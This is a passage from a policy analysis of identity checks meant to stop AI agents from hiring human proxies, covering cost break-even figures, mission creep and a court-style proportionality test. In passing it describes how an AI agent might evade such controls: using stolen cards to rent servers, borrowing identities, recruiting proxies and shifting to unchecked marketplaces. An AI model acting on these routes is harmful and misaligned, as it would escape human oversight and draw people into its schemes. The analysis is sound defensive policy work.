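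Even a narrow check can be hard to remove. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows's observation that a politician who supports more security "can never be proven wrong." If no attack happens, the measure seems to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of the same. Similarly, a marketplace that checked its requesters and found no AI systems couldn't tell whether the check had deterred them or there had been none. The authorities would have to decide beforehand what result would count against the check. For example, they could have testers try to get agents past it, and drop it if most attempts succeeded.

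### Savings from ordinary fraud

A check might pay for itself even if no AI system ever hired anyone, because it would also stop ordinary criminals. Bostrom argues, for example, that the surveillance device could plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime and reducing the cost of police, courts and prisons.

Preventing fraud lowers the cost that the AI threat has to justify in the break-even test. If the $2 billion check prevented $1.5 billion of fraud a year, only $500 million would remain. With a $1 trillion loss and an r of 1%, p would then have to exceed 5% instead of 20%. If the check prevented more than $2 billion of fraud a year, it would save more than it cost, whatever the value of p.

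The argument is plausible for gig marketplaces, where fraud is common enough that even crude screening rules find plenty of it. But the success of such rules is also the argument's main weakness. If simple task screening could stop $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion for a small fraction of the cost, only the other $300 million should count as a benefit of the identity check, and the threshold for p would be 17%, not much lower than before.

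Some of the expected savings from preventing fraud may not exist, because fraudsters could move from a marketplace with checks to one without them. A check on gig workers would also miss requesters who commit fraud, much as Jharkhand's fingerprint checks missed the shopkeepers who stole grain. Nobody knows how much crime even money-laundering rules prevent. A government that relies on fraud savings to justify a check should therefore test it on a few platforms first and measure the savings.

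### How powers spread

The usual reply to the argument from fraud is that powers granted for one purpose spread to others. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples for and against this. Terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite encouraged the growth of FBI surveillance, which continued after the attacks ended. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should have guaranteed access to private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

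A power can also spread without anyone acting. The American threshold for reporting cash payments has stayed the same, so inflation alone has brought far more ordinary payments under the rule. Regulators have warned banks about lending to people who are not authorised to work, so records that banks collected to verify their customers could become useful for enforcing immigration law. A register of everyone who had posted a job to a stranger would interest tax inspectors, divorce lawyers and the police.

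A check need not lead to mass surveillance. The encryption controls show that people can reverse a measure, but it helped that companies wanted to sell the software, and people who lose a gig account have no such allies.

A government also cannot consistently justify the check by its benefits against fraud while promising to use the records only against AI systems acting without permission. Counting what the tax authority or the fraud squad would gain from the records means accepting that the power will spread beyond its original purpose. The government could instead write one other purpose into the law, such as fighting fraud on the same platform, and count only the benefits of those two purposes.

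Bostrom suggests technical safeguards under which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see a record, and each body sees only what it needs. These would make secret misuse harder, but a legislature could still change the rules later. Deleting the documents soon after the check gives stronger protection, because a later government cannot repurpose deleted records.

### Three measures under the proportionality test

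Many courts apply a four-step proportionality test to measures that limit a right. The measure must have a legitimate aim and must help to achieve it. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, its benefit must justify the harm it does to the people affected.

After the September 11 attacks, Parliament allowed the British government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In a 2004 case that Macdonald describes, the House of Lords ruled against the detentions. Most of the judges deferred to the government on whether there was a public emergency, though several had serious doubts, because they considered this mainly a political judgement. They ruled against the detentions because the government was dealing with British suspects without locking them up, so it could not be necessary to lock up the foreign ones. A court might similarly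 accept a government's word that AI proxies are a danger and still reject a badly designed check.

Preventing an AI system from using people to cause serious harm is clearly a legitimate aim, so all three measures below pass the first step. The table also gives a break-even figure for each measure, assuming a loss of $1 trillion and a cost of $40 per person checked, as in the gig-worker example. The numbers of people and the values of r are guesses.

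| Measure | Weakest step | People checked | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify requesters on marketplaces open to AI agents | Necessity | 2 million | $80 million | 1% | 0.8% a year |
| Identify every gig worker | Helping to achieve the aim | 50 million | $2 billion | 0.01% | 20 disasters a year |
| Identify every cloud customer | Whether the benefit is worth the cost | 30 million | $1.2 billion | 0.5% | 24% a year |

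Identifying requesters is the best targeted of the three, because it applies to the party who wants the task done. An agent could borrow an identity or use its owner's account, but hiring would be harder, and investigators would have a name to start from. It is harder to show that identification is necessary, because a marketplace could instead cap the number of jobs from unidentified requesters, ask agents to show who operates them, or accept a credential proving that the requester is a person. A court would have to decide whether these alternatives work as well. A cap would not stop an agent that needed only one errand, and an anonymous credential would not lead investigators to anyone, so the government would have a reasonable case for asking for names. That case would be stronger for jobs that involve opening accounts, renting servers or handling dangerous materials than for jobs like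 putting up a shelf. It would be weaker if agents moved to other marketplaces. If r fell to 0.1%, the chance of disaster needed to justify the costs would rise to 8% a year.

Identifying every gig worker fails at the second step because an AI proxy is a real person with real documents and passes the check. The check might help the police identify a proxy afterwards, but platforms that pay workers usually already have payment details that can do this. Platforms may have other good reasons to check workers, such as passenger safety or the law on who may work, but a court would have to weigh the check against each of those aims separately. The threat from AI proxies adds almost nothing to the case for checking workers, while anyone the check wrongly excludes may lose their income the same day.

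Identifying every cloud customer would achieve a little more. An agent can now rent a small server with an email address and a stolen card number, without involving anyone. If the provider demanded a passport, the agent would have to pay someone to supply one, and that person could become a witness. The requirement would also give the agent a new reason to recruit an AI proxy. A check on only very large customers would miss the $5 server, and a check on only foreigners would be hard to defend after the 2004 ruling, since an AI system could just as easily hire a citizen. The government could therefore argue that it needed to check everyone, but it would then have to justify the harm. Dissidents and journalists' sources would lose their anonymity, and small providers could spend two months' revenue on checking each customer, while an agent with $150 to spend on a helper would still get its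 server.
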